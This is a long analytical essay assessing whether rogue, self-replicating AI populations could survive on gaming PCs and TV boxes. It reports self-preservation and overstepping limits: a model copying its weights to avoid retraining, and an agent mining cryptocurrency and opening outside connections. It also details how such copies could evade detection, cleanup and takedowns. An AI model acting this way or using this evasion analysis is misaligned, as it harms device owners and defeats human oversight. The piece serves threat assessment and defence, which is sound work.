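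Other experiments have found attempts that were less obviously connected to the task. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Greenblatt and colleagues in which Claude 3 Opus copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials. The researchers had first trained it on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The rate was 0.5% in the control condition. A specific trigger can therefore produce the behaviour in a model that otherwise rarely shows it, which is consistent with the UK AI Security Institute's report of no spontaneous attempts.

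The best evidence from outside a staged test comes from *Let It Flow* (2025), Alibaba's paper on training its ROME model. The paper reports that the company's cloud firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. The team compared the firewall's timestamps with the training logs and traced the violations to the agent itself. It had used the servers' GPUs to mine cryptocurrency and had opened a connection to an outside computer. Its tasks neither asked for nor required either action, and the paper calls them "instrumental side effects" of training. The paper describes no case of the model copying itself, but acquiring resources without instructions is one of the steps that replication would need.

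Air and colleagues expect that training models for long tasks could give them a drive for self-preservation, because an agent does better at a long task if it survives, controls more resources and avoids being switched off. For now, though, there is little evidence that a small model would spread for months on its own initiative.

A small model might not need such a drive. The prompt is copied along with the weights, so a standing instruction can have the same effect as a lasting goal. If somebody gives an agent on a home computer wide permissions and tells it to keep a service running no matter what, every copy gets the same instruction. Zhang and colleagues note that individual developers usually run agents without the access controls that large companies have, and they mention a misconfigured agent that kept adding copies on a user's cluster without limit. Such an accident seems more likely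 than a small model developing a goal of multiplying.

Such an accident is harder to catch on household hardware. Alibaba discovered what its model was doing because a professionally managed firewall was monitoring the servers. A model on someone's gaming PC is outside the datacenter from the start, with no company reviewing its activity.

### A frontier model that escapes

Nolan reports that some frontier models may have more than 5 trillion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights would take up 2.5 terabytes. Holding them would require 79 RTX 5090s, and running the model would take more memory still. An escaped frontier model would therefore have to find datacenter chips, split itself across many household machines, or create a smaller successor.

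If the AI system finds datacenter chips, it doesn't need household machines. It would need 32 chips with 80 GB of memory each, or four typical servers, and it would depend on whoever owns those servers.

Splitting a model across 79 gaming PCs would make it very unreliable and slow. If each PC were available 95% of the time, independently of the others, all of them would be available together less than 2% of the time. Keeping every piece on two machines would raise this to about 82%, but each copy of the model would then occupy 158 good gaming PCs that their owners also use. At 50 milliseconds per handover between homes, the handovers alone would take about four seconds per token, or five days for a task of 110,000 tokens.

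Household machines could store such a model more easily than they could run it. The whole file would fit on a 4-terabyte consumer backup drive. An escaped model might leave dormant copies in homes until better hardware was available, but something else would have to maintain them in the meantime.

### Would a smaller successor do?

Air and colleagues suggest that an escaped model could get around its size through distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one, or model substitution, which means using a small model that somebody else has already trained. Substitution takes much less work, and Claude Opus 4.6 was already good at installing a Qwen model on a new machine.

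A successor that runs on consumer hardware would be a weaker agent and would have the same trouble sustaining itself as other small models. It might also refuse to cooperate. In the third round of the Palisade chain experiments, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused its instructions in 327 of 421 runs. A frontier model might be able to fine-tune its successor to stop refusing, but that would take time and computing power.

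It is also doubtful that the successor would want the same things. *Persona Self-Replication Experiment* (2026), another LessWrong post, reports a test of something similar. The researchers trained GPT-4o to adopt a persona from Reddit that presents itself as an awakened AI. With help from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the persona then specified what a successor should be like. The researchers turned this specification into 50 training conversations and used them to fine-tune Llama-3.3-70B and a fresh copy of GPT-4o.

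In tests without the persona's prompt, training raised GPT-4o's preference for the persona over six alternative identities from −1.08 to +1.38, but raised Llama-3.3-70B's only from +0.25 to +0.42. Transfer to a different model was therefore much weaker, and Llama-3.3-70B is still slightly too big for the best gaming card.

In a second test, the original persona had to pick its own answer from a pair, 50 times. It did little better than chance against either successor, choosing correctly 58% of the time against GPT-4o and 52% against Llama. But both successors had been given the persona's prompt. When the GPT-4o successor ran without it, the original chose correctly 98% of the time. When the researchers gave the prompt to an untrained GPT-4o, the original mistook that model's answers for its own in 78% of pairs. Much of the resemblance therefore came from the prompt, and perhaps the persona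 wasn't a very good judge. Even if the successors sounded like the original, they may not have pursued the same goals, which the experiment didn't test.

Whether a successor is useful depends on the escaped model's goals. If its goal is to keep existing, a different model doesn't help. A weak successor may be better than none if the goal is to bring about some outcome in the world and the successor works toward the same outcome. The escaped model would then have to make another AI system share its goals and check that it does, which is the problem its own developers failed to solve. A cautious model might choose to run on a handful of datacenter servers rather than create thousands of successors it couldn't trust.

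### Agents that rent their inference

An agent can also spread without a model of its own. *Personality Self-Replicators*, by eggsyntax, is named after agents that do this. The idea came from OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework that became very popular in early 2026. About 50 KB of text files define an OpenClaw agent, including its personality and instructions. The framework is free to download, and a model company runs the model. To replicate, the agent copies its files to another server and starts the framework there.

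Agents that rent a model need to copy only their own text files, which take less than a second to upload. A 27B model at 4 bits is about 270,000 times as large. These agents can also change easily, by adding a line to their files, so selection could begin early. While they can rent a frontier model, they are more capable than any model that runs on consumer hardware.

But the same arrangement makes them easier to stop. A hosting company can close the server, a model company can block the requests, and payment firms can cut off the money. Switching providers helps only if another one has a good enough model. In March, eggsyntax thought only the most sophisticated models could work as long-running agents, which left a few companies able to shut down most such agents.

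A partial precedent is the "awakened" personas that spread on GPT-4o in 2025 by persuading users to pass on their prompts. *Persona Self-Replication Experiment* recounts that OpenAI trained its models against these personas, sent suspicious conversations to a different model, and finally removed GPT-4o from its chat service. The wave ended, although the prompts are still available. It might have continued if OpenAI had not controlled the weights or if another developer had hosted the personas. The personas also needed human help to spread, so they were easier to stop than agents that copy themselves would be.

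According to the LessWrong argument, AI populations that run their own weights will mostly displace those that rent inference, once the models they can run are capable enough. Nobody could cut off their inference, so they would survive crackdowns that shut down the others. Agents that rent would keep a few niches where running their own model is too expensive.

The prediction is plausible, but an agent could also combine the two designs. It could rent a frontier model while it can and switch to a local one when a provider blocks it. A gaming PC would then provide the model in place of the company, much as machines with GPUs do for weaker devices in the worm that Guan and colleagues built. The agent would lose a lot of ability in the switch, though.

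eggsyntax considers weight replication a much graver threat, partly on the assumption that it takes a model advanced enough to make takeover a real risk. That assumption lasted about two months, until the Palisade chain experiment with a 27B model. Nobody thinks a 27B model could take over the world.

### Where household hardware changes the outcome

To see how much each kind of population depends on consumer machines, suppose that none of them could run a useful model:

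| How the population begins | What it would lose |
|---|---|
| Deliberate release of a small model | Most of its possible hosts |
| Small model acting on its own initiative | Its unsupervised starting point, and most of its possible hosts |
| Escape of a frontier model | The option of leaving a successor in people's homes |
| Agent that rents inference | A fallback when providers block it |

Household hardware therefore matters mainly for small open-weight models. Of the two ways a rogue population of these models could start, deliberate release is more likely, because it doesn't depend on a propensity that researchers have rarely seen outside staged tests. For an escaped frontier model, household hardware matters only if the model accepts a smaller one as its successor. For an agent that rents inference, it matters only after the agent's providers have cut it off.

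## Would the population still need money or rented computers?

A population running on household machines could do without money or rented computers. The owners would pay for the hardware and electricity, so no copy would need a bank account or have to pass an identity check. But the population would have to keep getting onto new machines as it lost old ones, and criminal gangs already compete for many of the machines that are easiest to break into. How worthwhile this would be depends partly on how hard it would be for a rogue AI to pay its own expenses.

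### What METR thought rogue agents could afford

METR made the fullest estimate in its rogue replication threat model, published in November 2024. It looked at income, hardware and the risk of shutdown, and found no decisive barrier to a large population of rogue AIs.

METR considered existing fraud markets as a source of income for rogue agents. One is business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier to get a company to send money to the wrong account. METR estimated that rogue agents with 5% of this market would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Air and colleagues put the rental price of a suitable chip at $1 to $2 an hour, so $200 million would rent between 11,000 and 23,000 chips for a year. But the 5% share is an assumption, and rogue agents would have to win it from experienced criminals.

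A rogue AI isn't a legal person, which could make it hard to buy GPUs, but METR thought basic identity checks would probably not stop a competent agent. METR's argument included consumer hardware from the start, since agents could also buy gaming cards from ordinary shops. METR estimated that these cards made up about 10% of the computing power then available for inference. It does not appear to have revised these figures since, and the gaming share is probably smaller now because datacenters have grown quickly.

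METR still gave the threat lower priority than others. A population can be large and hard to remove without being able to do much harm, and AI systems inside companies may have better opportunities to do so. METR's later *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it highly robust. These agents would not need money or household machines, because their developer already pays for the computers.

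### The dispute over paying for computing

Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, argued that the AI safety community was neglecting self-copying agents. For a population to sustain itself, he wrote, an agent running on a GPU that costs $1 an hour would have to earn at least $1 an hour, continuously and without help. Any surplus could pay for more copies. He expected growth to level off eventually, leaving a population that persists somewhat like an endemic virus.

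His condition fits the formula for viability. If each copy earns *e* dollars an hour and pays *c* dollars an hour for its hardware, the surplus pays for

*b* = (*e* − *c*) ÷ *c*

new copies a month, ignoring other costs. A population that loses 30% of its copies a month therefore has to earn 30% more than its rent. At $1 an hour, that means $1.30 per copy.

Critics in the online discussion doubted that such agents could spend what they earned. One accepted that crime is hard to stop but thought payments for computing would be relatively easy to block. A population that spends a lot of money has to get past law enforcement and general scrutiny, and it becomes more visible as it grows. To stay relevant, it would also have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies, despite having far less computing power.

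Others replied that in a world like today's, keeping rogue agents away from all GPUs would take an extreme effort. Gaming cards and datacenter chips are spread around the world, many are untracked, and plenty of sellers ask for little identification. Some countries might also keep looser rules even if others tightened theirs. One participant had rented three servers with eight H100s each the week before without any identity check, though this is a single anecdote about a human customer.

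The people on this side argued only that small, separate groups of roughly human-level agents might be hard to shut down completely, even with a concerted global effort. They did not expect rogue agents to get even 5% of the world's GPUs, and they thought takeover would require much more than the ability to replicate.

The two sides disagreed partly because the critics mostly had in mind a population that could rival AI companies, while their opponents meant one that merely survives. Controls on large purchases would hinder the first kind a lot and the second much less. Viability requires only survival, so the critics' argument doesn't rule out a viable population that covers its own costs.

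The same discussion raises an economic objection that is harder to answer. Companies will run the same models for profit, under human control, and competition among them will push the price of AI work down toward the cost of the computing it uses. An agent that rents its hardware at the market price then has no money left to make new copies. In the formula, *e* falls to *c* and *b* falls to zero. Fraud might still pay better than honest work, but human criminals can use the same models, so competition would reduce those profits too.

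Tests from 2025 give some support to both sides. In AISI's *RepliBench*, models were good at using computing providers' websites, choosing suitable servers and handling cryptocurrency. They had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. But they failed completely at a simple identity check, which suggested that they would have trouble using ordinary financial services without human help. AISI expected scores on that check to improve substantially as image generation got better, so this barrier may have weakened a lot since. Many of the services in the tests were simulated, and later in 2025 AISI still considered models unlikely to replicate under real-world conditions.

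### Someone else pays

On a compromised home computer, *c* is zero because the owner pays for the electricity. A gaming PC that draws 400 watts around the clock uses about 290 kilowatt-hours a month, which costs about $50 at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour. Renting a datacenter chip at $1 to $2 an hour would cost the population $730 to $1,460 a month. A population running on compromised computers doesn't have to earn anything, so competition from cheap legitimate AI services can't put it out of business, and it makes no payments that could be blocked.

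Guan and colleagues describe the same advantage for a human attacker. Their worm ran on stolen computing power, so each further infection cost the attacker nothing. They call this a destabilizing economic asymmetry, because defenders must still pay to protect every machine.

A new copy costs no money, but it takes repeated attempts. The worm gained full control in 44% of attempts and then started a copy in 88% of those cases, which works out to about 2.6 attempts per new copy. Every machine on that network had a planted weakness. If only one machine in 20 had one, and the worm had to make a full attempt on each to find out, a new copy would take about 52 attempts.

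Renting servers would also give the population more reliable hosting than it would get on household computers. A cloud company replaces broken disks, keeps the power on and leaves a customer's server alone as long as the bills are paid. A household owner who doesn't know that a copy is on their computer has no reason to keep the copy running. Reliable hosting matters a lot for small models because they are bad at repairing faults.

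The routes compare roughly like this:

| Route | Who pays | Identity check | What the population has to keep getting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting datacenter chips | The population | Often | Income |
| Buying gaming cards | The population | Rarely | Income, and people to install the cards |
| Taking over household machines | The owner | None | Access to new machines |
| Running on a supporter's machine | The supporter | None | New supporters |

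The first and third routes also require different abilities. A population that rents computers has to be good at making money and dealing with companies, while one that takes over household machines has to be good at breaking into them and has to keep doing so as owners replace or repair their devices.

### Criminals want the same devices

Access to household devices is already a business. Krebs on Security (2026), a cybercrime news site, reports that the Kimwolf botnet has infected more than two million devices and forces them to relay traffic for ad fraud, account takeovers and mass copying of websites, and to join attacks that knock sites offline. About two-thirds of the infected devices are Android TV boxes with no built-in security or authentication. Anthropic split a model across the same general type of device.

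Gangs also take devices from each other. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that Aisuru, a botnet of about 300,000 routers, cameras and similar devices, had steadily outcompeted nearly all other such botnets, and that its owners continuously scanned the internet for more devices. Trend Micro, a security company, describes an older "worm war" in which criminals captured home routers from their rivals. FastNetMon's more recent *Aisuru and KimWolf disrupted, but the botnet cycle continues* describes a botnet on tens of thousands of Android TV devices that aggressively removes competing malware.

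For a rogue population, this competition would lower *b*, because fewer easy devices would be free, and raise *d*, because rivals would evict some of its copies. AI copies would be at a particular disadvantage on weak devices. A language model needs most of a TV box's memory and can take more than a day to set up, whereas a program that relays traffic can be small and quick to install. A rival that scans constantly could easily take the device before the model was running.

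Still, the supply of devices can grow. Aisuru dominated its rivals in October 2025, yet Kimwolf passed two million infections over the following months, largely by finding a new way to reach devices. An AI system that can work out its own approach to each device might also find devices that the gangs have missed. This is speculation for now, because GLM-5.2 spread only between devices that the researchers had left open.

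These botnets consist mostly of routers, cameras and TV boxes, so they are weak evidence about competition for gaming PCs. Criminals have long installed cryptocurrency miners on computers with good graphics cards. Those miners use the same chip a model would need, so a rogue population would probably have rivals there as well.

### Part-time machines

Unlike a rented server, a home computer is available for only part of the day. Suppose a gaming PC is on for eight hours a day and its owner plays games for three of them. The graphics card is then free for five hours, so about five such PCs would provide as many hours as one rented chip. The copy of the AI on each PC would also have to restart every day. A datacenter chip can handle many requests at once, so it may do as much work as many home computers, even if they are never switched off.

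TV boxes are such poor value that a population would hardly ever choose to buy them, so they make sense as hosts only if somebody else has already bought them. The 15 boxes in Anthropic's experiment cost $825, which would rent a datacenter chip for 550 hours at $1.50 an hour. In that time, the chip would generate about 79 million tokens at 40 tokens per second, a cautious estimate for the same 26B model. The boxes would take more than six years to generate as many.

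Zhou and Freeman likewise consider datacenter GPUs a clear, high-value target for an AI worm, although they don't think it strictly needs them. A population that could get datacenter chips would probably use them and keep household machines as a reserve. It might not have to pay for them either. Guan and colleagues point out that a future worm could use its victims' cloud computing and paid access to AI models, which they deliberately kept their own worm from doing. But the victim would get the bill and the cloud company could close the account, so the population would again be subject to the central control that household hardware is supposed to avoid.

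### People who host an agent willingly

A population can also get household hardware without breaking into anything. Some online marketplaces let people rent out their gaming cards by the hour. An agent renting these cards would still need money, and the marketplace could ban it, but it could use home computers all over the world. It wouldn't need to pay for computing that volunteers donated. Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins, has run on volunteers' computers since 2000, which shows that people will donate computing power for years if they like the cause.

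A rogue AI might also find volunteers. The creator of Automaton already likes the idea of releasing self-replicating agents, and during the GPT-4o persona wave, users passed on prompts at an AI's request. Keeping an agent running at home is harder than pasting a prompt, since it takes an expensive computer and some patience. But it wouldn't take many people. If 1,000 people each host a copy and 5% of them lose interest each month, the population needs 50 new hosts a month to stay the same size, or one recruit for every 20 existing hosts.

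A willing host would pay for the electricity, restart the model after a crash and install newer weights, and could open accounts under a real name. That would make up for much of what small models do badly, and the host could pass the identity check that the models in AISI's tests failed. The population also wouldn't have to compete with criminals for devices.

Some of these populations would not be rogue, because a person who directs an agent and can stop it is its operator. The case is less clear when hosts let their copies act as they like. Each host can switch off one machine, but none controls the population, and the copies can move to other hosts if one backs out. Such a population could be viable but small, because few people are likely to volunteer. Its hosts would also be easier to identify and put under legal pressure than the unwitting owners of devices in a botnet like Kimwolf.

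The population could also come back after a shutdown. Segerie argued that even restarting every cloud provider's machines would not be enough to prevent this, because individuals could download the model and launch it again.

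## Would infected machines be noticed and cleaned?

The owner of a gaming PC would probably notice a rogue copy within weeks, because the model would take over the graphics card they use for games, but the owner of a TV box might never notice. Defenders have often cut large groups of infected household devices off from the criminals who ran them, but they have been much slower to clean the devices. A rogue population that carries its own weights doesn't need orders from anyone, so its losses would depend mostly on how fast people clean or replace their machines.

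### The signs of a running model

A graphics card that runs a model around the clock uses a lot of electricity:

kilowatt-hours = watts × hours ÷ 1,000

A 350-watt card running all day uses 8.4 kWh, or 252 kWh over a 30-day month, which costs about $43 at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour. The average US household uses around 900 kWh a month, so its consumption would rise by more than a quarter. All of that energy becomes heat in the room, and the fans run loudly to cool the card.

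The owner may notice the missing graphics memory first. A 27B model leaves only about 10 GB free on a 24 GB card, and its context takes up much of that. Demanding games would stutter or fail to start. People who spend a lot on a graphics card tend to look into such problems, and Windows can show them which program is using the memory.

A copy that does less work is harder to notice. If the model runs for only five hours a day, the card uses 1.75 kWh a day and adds about $9 to the monthly bill, which many families would overlook. But that copy also has only about a fifth as much time to look for new hosts as one that runs all day.

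These signs almost disappear on a TV box. A box that draws 5 watts uses about 60 cents' worth of electricity a month running constantly, and many boxes have no fan. Films may play badly, but people don't expect a $55 box to perform well.

Copying the model to another machine leaves a different sign, a large transfer:

hours = gigabytes × 8,000 ÷ megabits per second ÷ 3,600

Uploading a 27B model at 4 bits (13.5 GB) over a home connection with an upload speed of 20 Mbit/s takes 1.5 hours, and video calls might suffer during the upload. A 9B model at 4 bits (4.5 GB) takes half an hour. On the receiving end, the transfer looks much like a game download, and many games are several times larger.

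A model split across several devices, like the one Anthropic ran on 15 TV boxes, also produces steady traffic between them. If each box passes on 6 kilobytes per token at 0.39 tokens per second, it sends about 200 MB a day. Streaming a high-definition film uses that much in about five minutes, so the volume wouldn't attract attention. The pattern of traffic might, because TV boxes normally receive video from a few large companies and don't need to exchange data with other TV boxes day and night.

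According to Huxiu's account of Anthropic's October study, the researchers expect unusual data transfers and growing communication between devices to reveal a distributed AI program. Arntz (2026), in *AI worms could spread across your smart devices, Anthropic warns*, likewise thinks that large transfers and sustained communication could make replication easier to detect outside the laboratory. Red Code recommends that defenders also look for unauthorized software installation, unusual debugging activity and long-running inference on consumer devices.

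Red Code adds that because installation takes days on weak hardware, defenders have a substantial window to respond. That is true on a monitored network, but in most homes nobody would be looking during those days.

### The precedent of hidden cryptocurrency mining

Criminals have secretly used other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency for more than a decade. A hidden miner keeps a processor busy for hours, heats the room and raises the electricity bill, much as a hidden model would. The practice has survived, which suggests that owners don't reliably notice these effects.

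Illicit cryptocurrency mining on infected machines has not died out. The security company SonicWall recorded about 1.06 billion attempted mining attacks in 2023, most of which presumably failed. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil, who studied 1.2 million malicious mining programs in 2019, linked illicit mining to more than 4.4% of all Monero, a cryptocurrency that criminals like because it is hard to trace. Miners earn coins roughly in proportion to the computing power they contribute, so infected machines must have supplied about that share of the total.

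Crackonosh, a cryptocurrency miner that spread through pirated copies of popular games, reached the kind of household a rogue AI population would want. When the security company Avast described it in June 2021, it had infected more than 222,000 computers. It had been circulating since at least June 2018, so it lasted about three years before anyone published a full account of it.

People usually find cryptocurrency-mining malware in one of three ways. Antivirus software recognizes the program, the owner investigates a hot and slow computer, or network monitoring detects connections to a mining pool, a service that lets miners combine their work and share the proceeds. A rogue model would have no pool to contact. Antivirus software might also have more trouble recognizing it, since hobbyists run the same models with the same software.

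There don't seem to be good figures for how long a miner survives on a home computer, but whole mining networks can last for years. Smominru had infected about 526,000 Windows machines, mostly servers, when the security company Proofpoint described it in January 2018. In August 2019 another company, Guardicore, found that it had infected 90,000 machines in a month, and that about a quarter of its victims had been infected more than once. A machine can be reinfected after the miner is deleted if the flaw that let it in is still there.

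So heavy use of an infected machine can go on for a long time without the owner acting. A model would still be more conspicuous than a cryptocurrency miner on a gaming PC. Monero mining mostly uses the main processor, which leaves the graphics card free for games, and it needs little memory. A 27B model occupies more than half of the graphics memory while it is loaded, even when idle.

### Would moving the weights give it away?

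In Live Science's article on the Palisade experiments, *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, cybersecurity experts objected that moving a model of hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably generate a lot of suspicious traffic. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, said that replicating a full language model is not like copying a small worm, and that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Claude Mythos could not feasibly replicate itself because it needs too many resources.

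Watkins is right about frontier models, and the objection is a good one for company servers. Palisade's largest open model had a 119 GB weights file. Transferring it would take up an entire 1,000 Mbit/s company connection for 16 minutes, which would look very odd to anyone monitoring a web server. Alibaba's firewall caught the ROME agent over smaller irregularities. Companies also transfer large backups, so a big transfer doesn't prove that a server is infected, but a security team can check whether somebody scheduled it.

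The objection is weaker for a gaming PC. A 27B model at 4 bits is 13.5 GB, about a ninth of the size of Palisade's file. An internet provider can see how much data a household uses, but a transfer of that size would use only a little over 1% of a one-terabyte monthly allowance, so it would probably go unnoticed. The owner would discover the copy later, when games stopped working.

The objection hardly applies to TV boxes. Almost nobody inspects their traffic, and many already relay data for strangers without the owner's knowledge. Krebs on Security's *Is Your Android TV Streaming Box Part of a Botnet?* (2025) describes the Superbox, a streaming device sold through Best Buy and Walmart for around $400. Security experts warn that its software makes the home network carry other people's traffic. A household that doesn't notice this probably won't notice the 200 MB of daily traffic from running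 a piece of a language model.

### How botnet takedowns have worked

In an ordinary botnet, each infected device regularly contacts a server that the criminals control to get instructions. Defenders look for the web addresses of those servers. With a court order, or help from the companies that register addresses, they can redirect the traffic to their own computer, called a sinkhole. The devices then stop receiving instructions, and the defenders can see which internet connections the infected devices are using.

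The results have varied a lot:

| Botnet | Size | What defenders switched off | Machines still infected | Did it return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker | Perhaps 9 million in early 2009 | Web addresses it used to get orders | Nearly 1 million after six years | No, its makers abandoned it |
| Emotet | 1.6 million between April 2020 and January 2021 | Several hundred servers | Few, since police removed it remotely | Yes, after ten months |
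| BadBox 2.0 | More than 1 million in March 2025, over 10 million by July | Part of its server network | Probably most | It was already the successor to an earlier BadBox |
| Kimwolf | More than 2 million | Servers, in March 2026 | Unknown | Yes, a new version was already running |
| XCPE | 1.3 million | Servers and web addresses, in October 2026 | Probably most | Too early to tell |

Conficker, a worm that spread between Windows computers from late 2008, is the most useful case for estimating how quickly people clean infected machines. Its makers abandoned it after defenders blocked their commands to it, but the worm stayed on the computers it had infected. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten found in 2015 that nearly a million machines were still infected. National centers set up to help people clean their computers had made no visible difference, and the infections disappeared more slowly than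 people replaced their Windows XP computers.

Estimates of Conficker's peak differ widely, but a fall from 9 million machines to 1 million in six years is a net loss of about 3% a month. The worm was no longer viable by the definition used here, yet it shrank this slowly with nobody directing it.

Defenders can do much better, as they did against Emotet. This malware spread mostly through email, and its operators sold other criminals access to the computers it infected. In January 2021, police from eight countries took over its servers and used its own update system to send out a program that would remove it that April. But even cleaning every machine doesn't prevent a new release. Emotet came back in November, when another gang's malware started installing it on new computers.

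BadBox 2.0 was much harder to remove because many of the infected devices, mostly cheap Android products, came with the malware already installed. In March 2025 the security company HUMAN, working with Google and others, cut off around half a million of them. Google sued the operators in July and put the number of infected devices at more than 10 million. Some of the increase may reflect better counting, but the takedown didn't eliminate the botnet.

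Kimwolf recovered even faster. *Boîtiers Android TV* (Bada, 2026) reports that the authorities seized Kimwolf's servers in March and made an arrest in May. Its operators were already replacing the version that the police took down with a seventh version, which had been running since February and did not rely on ordinary servers for its orders.

XCPE is the most recent case. According to Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026), Google concluded that the Chinese manufacturer Videostrong had put the malware on its own TV boxes. People involved in the takedown expect that it will also cut the botnet off from more than 10 million other infected systems, including healthcare devices and karaoke machines. But the takedown doesn't remove the malware from the boxes. IntelFusions' *Google takes down TV box maker's 1.3 million-device botnet* (2026)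 explains that the malware is part of the box's built-in software, so if the owner deletes it, it comes back when the box restarts.

### What changes when there is no server to seize

In all five cases, defenders targeted a central point. Zhou and Freeman argue that a replicator on household devices would be hard to shut down because it has no such point.

Besides losing an off switch, defenders would then have no server to turn into a sinkhole, and so no ready-made list of infected homes. They would also have no update system like the one police used to send a removal program to machines infected with Emotet. A rogue copy that lost contact with the others would carry on with its instructions, whereas a botnet is mostly harmless once its operators can no longer send it orders.

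This supports the third premise of the household argument, that no central party can switch the machines off. But defenders have broken up botnets that had no central server. Gameover Zeus, which stole banking details from between 500,000 and a million computers, passed its orders from one infected machine to another. In 2014 police and security companies fed those machines false contact addresses, so the machines connected to computers the police controlled.

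A population whose copies need to communicate might be open to the same treatment. The parts of a model split across machines have to stay in contact for every token, and copies that share notes need a channel for exchanging them. If copies download their weights from a public website, a sudden rush of requests from TV boxes could alert the site's owner. A copy that fits on one gaming PC and gets its weights from its parent has none of these weaknesses, but it runs on the kind of machine whose owner is most likely to find it.

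### Who could clean household machines

Internet providers have the best record of getting infections removed from devices that owners ignore. In a 2019 study, Çetin and colleagues worked with a provider whose customers had devices infected with Mirai, malware that takes over cameras, routers and similar products. The provider quarantined some of these customers, restricting their internet access and showing them instructions for cleaning the device. Within 14 days, 92% of the quarantined customers' infections were gone. Emailing customers had no observable effect compared with telling them nothing.

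Between 58% and 74% of infections disappeared even without a warning. Mirai does not survive a restart, so some owners probably removed it just by unplugging the device. Only 5% of the customers who had cleaned their devices had them reinfected in the following five months, although test devices in the laboratory were reinfected within minutes. The researchers couldn't explain the difference.

The study covered only 220 customers of one provider, but the difference from Conficker is large. The infection it tracked mostly vanished in two weeks, while Conficker declined by about 3% a month. How many copies a rogue population loses would therefore depend a lot on whether a copy restarts by itself after the owner reboots the machine.

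A provider can quarantine only customers it knows are infected. Without a sinkhole, it would need another source of evidence, such as a honeypot, a decoy device that records attempts to infect it. Red Code suggests using honeypots against AI worms. A population has to keep infecting new devices to replace its losses, so some copies would eventually try to infect a decoy and reveal the connection they came from. The provider would then have to decide whether cutting off a paying customer over a slow TV box was worth the trouble. Asghari and colleagues suspect that some providers decided it wasn't worth acting against Conficker.

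Microsoft is the company best placed to act on infected Windows PCs. It sends automatic security updates and a malware removal tool to computers around the world. In 2013 it used its security software to remove parts of a botnet called Sefnit from about two million computers. So the third premise is only partly true of gaming PCs. Microsoft can't switch them off, but once it can recognize a rogue copy, it can delete that copy from many of them at once.

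Cheap Android devices have no equally dependable protection. Google can scan for harmful apps on devices it has certified, but many off-brand boxes use a free version of Android and are never certified. Certification also didn't stop the manufacturer Videostrong, which exploited a gap in the tests, according to IntelFusions. Google has since changed its review process and banned the company from building certified devices. A manufacturer could normally clean its products by sending out an update, but Videostrong had installed the malware itself and was making money from it.

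App stores and retailers can reduce the number of new hosts by removing infected apps and refusing to sell suspect boxes, but this doesn't clean the boxes people already own. Arntz recommends that owners install updates, buy from companies that keep providing them, and avoid unofficial app stores. People with a neglected TV box are probably less likely than others to follow this advice.

Police can seize servers and arrest operators, and their cooperation has improved. Slashdot's *Cops Bust Botnet of 1.3 Million Android TV Boxes* (2026) reports that Japan's National Police Agency worked with security companies against XCPE, a botnet with devices in more than 200 countries and territories. An arrest would help against a rogue AI population if a person had released it and still had some control over it. With no operator to arrest, police would have to find and clean infected machines in every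 affected country, and few police forces have the legal power to change software on someone's television.

### Would identical weights make copies easier to find?

Every copy of a model has the same weights file unless something changes it. Antivirus companies can compute a file's fingerprint, a short string that practically no other file shares, and search for it on millions of computers. Writers of ordinary malware often alter their programs so that old fingerprints no longer match. A 13.5 GB weights file that must stay intact to work seems easier to detect.

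A search for the model's file would also flag people who installed it themselves. Suppose that among a million gaming PCs, one in 100 holds a popular open-weight model because its owner installed it, and one in 10,000 hosts a rogue copy of the same model. The search would find 10,000 hobbyists' copies and 100 rogue ones, so only about 1% of matches would be rogue. Deleting every match would anger many of the hobbyists.

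On TV boxes, by contrast, most matches would be rogue copies, because hardly anyone installs a language model on one deliberately. If one box in a million has a legitimate copy and one in 10,000 has a rogue one, 99% of matches are rogue copies.

A hobbyist might have the same model on a gaming PC, but wouldn't have the harness or the instructions, so those would be better evidence of a rogue copy. However, they are also the parts most likely to change. The worm that Guan and colleagues built altered its own code after failed attempts, and the notes that helped Qwen3.5-9B install a model would differ from one line of copies to another.

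Identical weights would help defenders more once they had captured a copy. They could run it on their own computers, see how it chooses targets, and look for situations it handles badly. Other copies would probably make the same mistakes, so a decoy that fooled one would likely fool the rest. To detect infected machines, security companies could then combine signs such as a known weights file, a graphics card that is busy all night, and repeated attempts to contact unfamiliar devices.

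That works on a gaming PC, which usually runs antivirus software that can check for all three. The fingerprint would be most reliable on cheap TV boxes, but most of them have no antivirus software to check for it.

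## How fast could such a population grow, and how much computing would it have?

Under favorable assumptions, a rogue population on cheap household devices could double every few days, but it would have very little computing power. Two million TV boxes could do about as much work as 40 datacenter chips. A population on gaming PCs would have far more computing power per machine, but probably much less in total than one large datacenter.

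### A formula for growth

The formula below splits the rate of new copies into the chance that an attempt succeeds and the time it takes. It is a simple illustration, not a result from any of the studies:

net growth per day = *s* ÷ *T* − *d*

Here *s* is the chance that an attempt produces a working copy, *T* is the number of days an attempt takes, and *d* is the fraction of copies that disappear each day. The formula assumes that every copy spends all its time trying to make another. A population is viable only if *s* ÷ *T* is at least *d*. The average copy lasts 1 ÷ *d* days, so copies have to last at least *T* ÷ *s* days on average.

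Zhou and Freeman's estimated setup times put *T* at 28 to 51 hours for a 9B model and 71 to 150 hours for a 26B model. Suppose an attempt takes 40 hours and succeeds 33% of the time, the rate at which Qwen3.6-27B produced working copies in tests by Air and colleagues. A copy then makes a new one every 121 hours on average, or about five days, so copies have to last that long on average for their number to hold steady. If nobody removes any, their number doubles every 3.5 days.

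That fits Zhou and Freeman's expectation of "a doubling time of days". There is also one measured growth rate for comparison. The worm that Guan and colleagues built spread from one machine to about 20 in a week, doubling roughly every day and a half. But it used datacenter GPUs, and every machine on the network had a planted weakness.

The 33% also comes from a very different setting, attacks on GPU servers, so it is worth trying other values:

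| Model | Time per attempt | Chance of success | Doubling time with no losses | Average life needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B | 28 hours | 84% | 1 day | 1.4 days |
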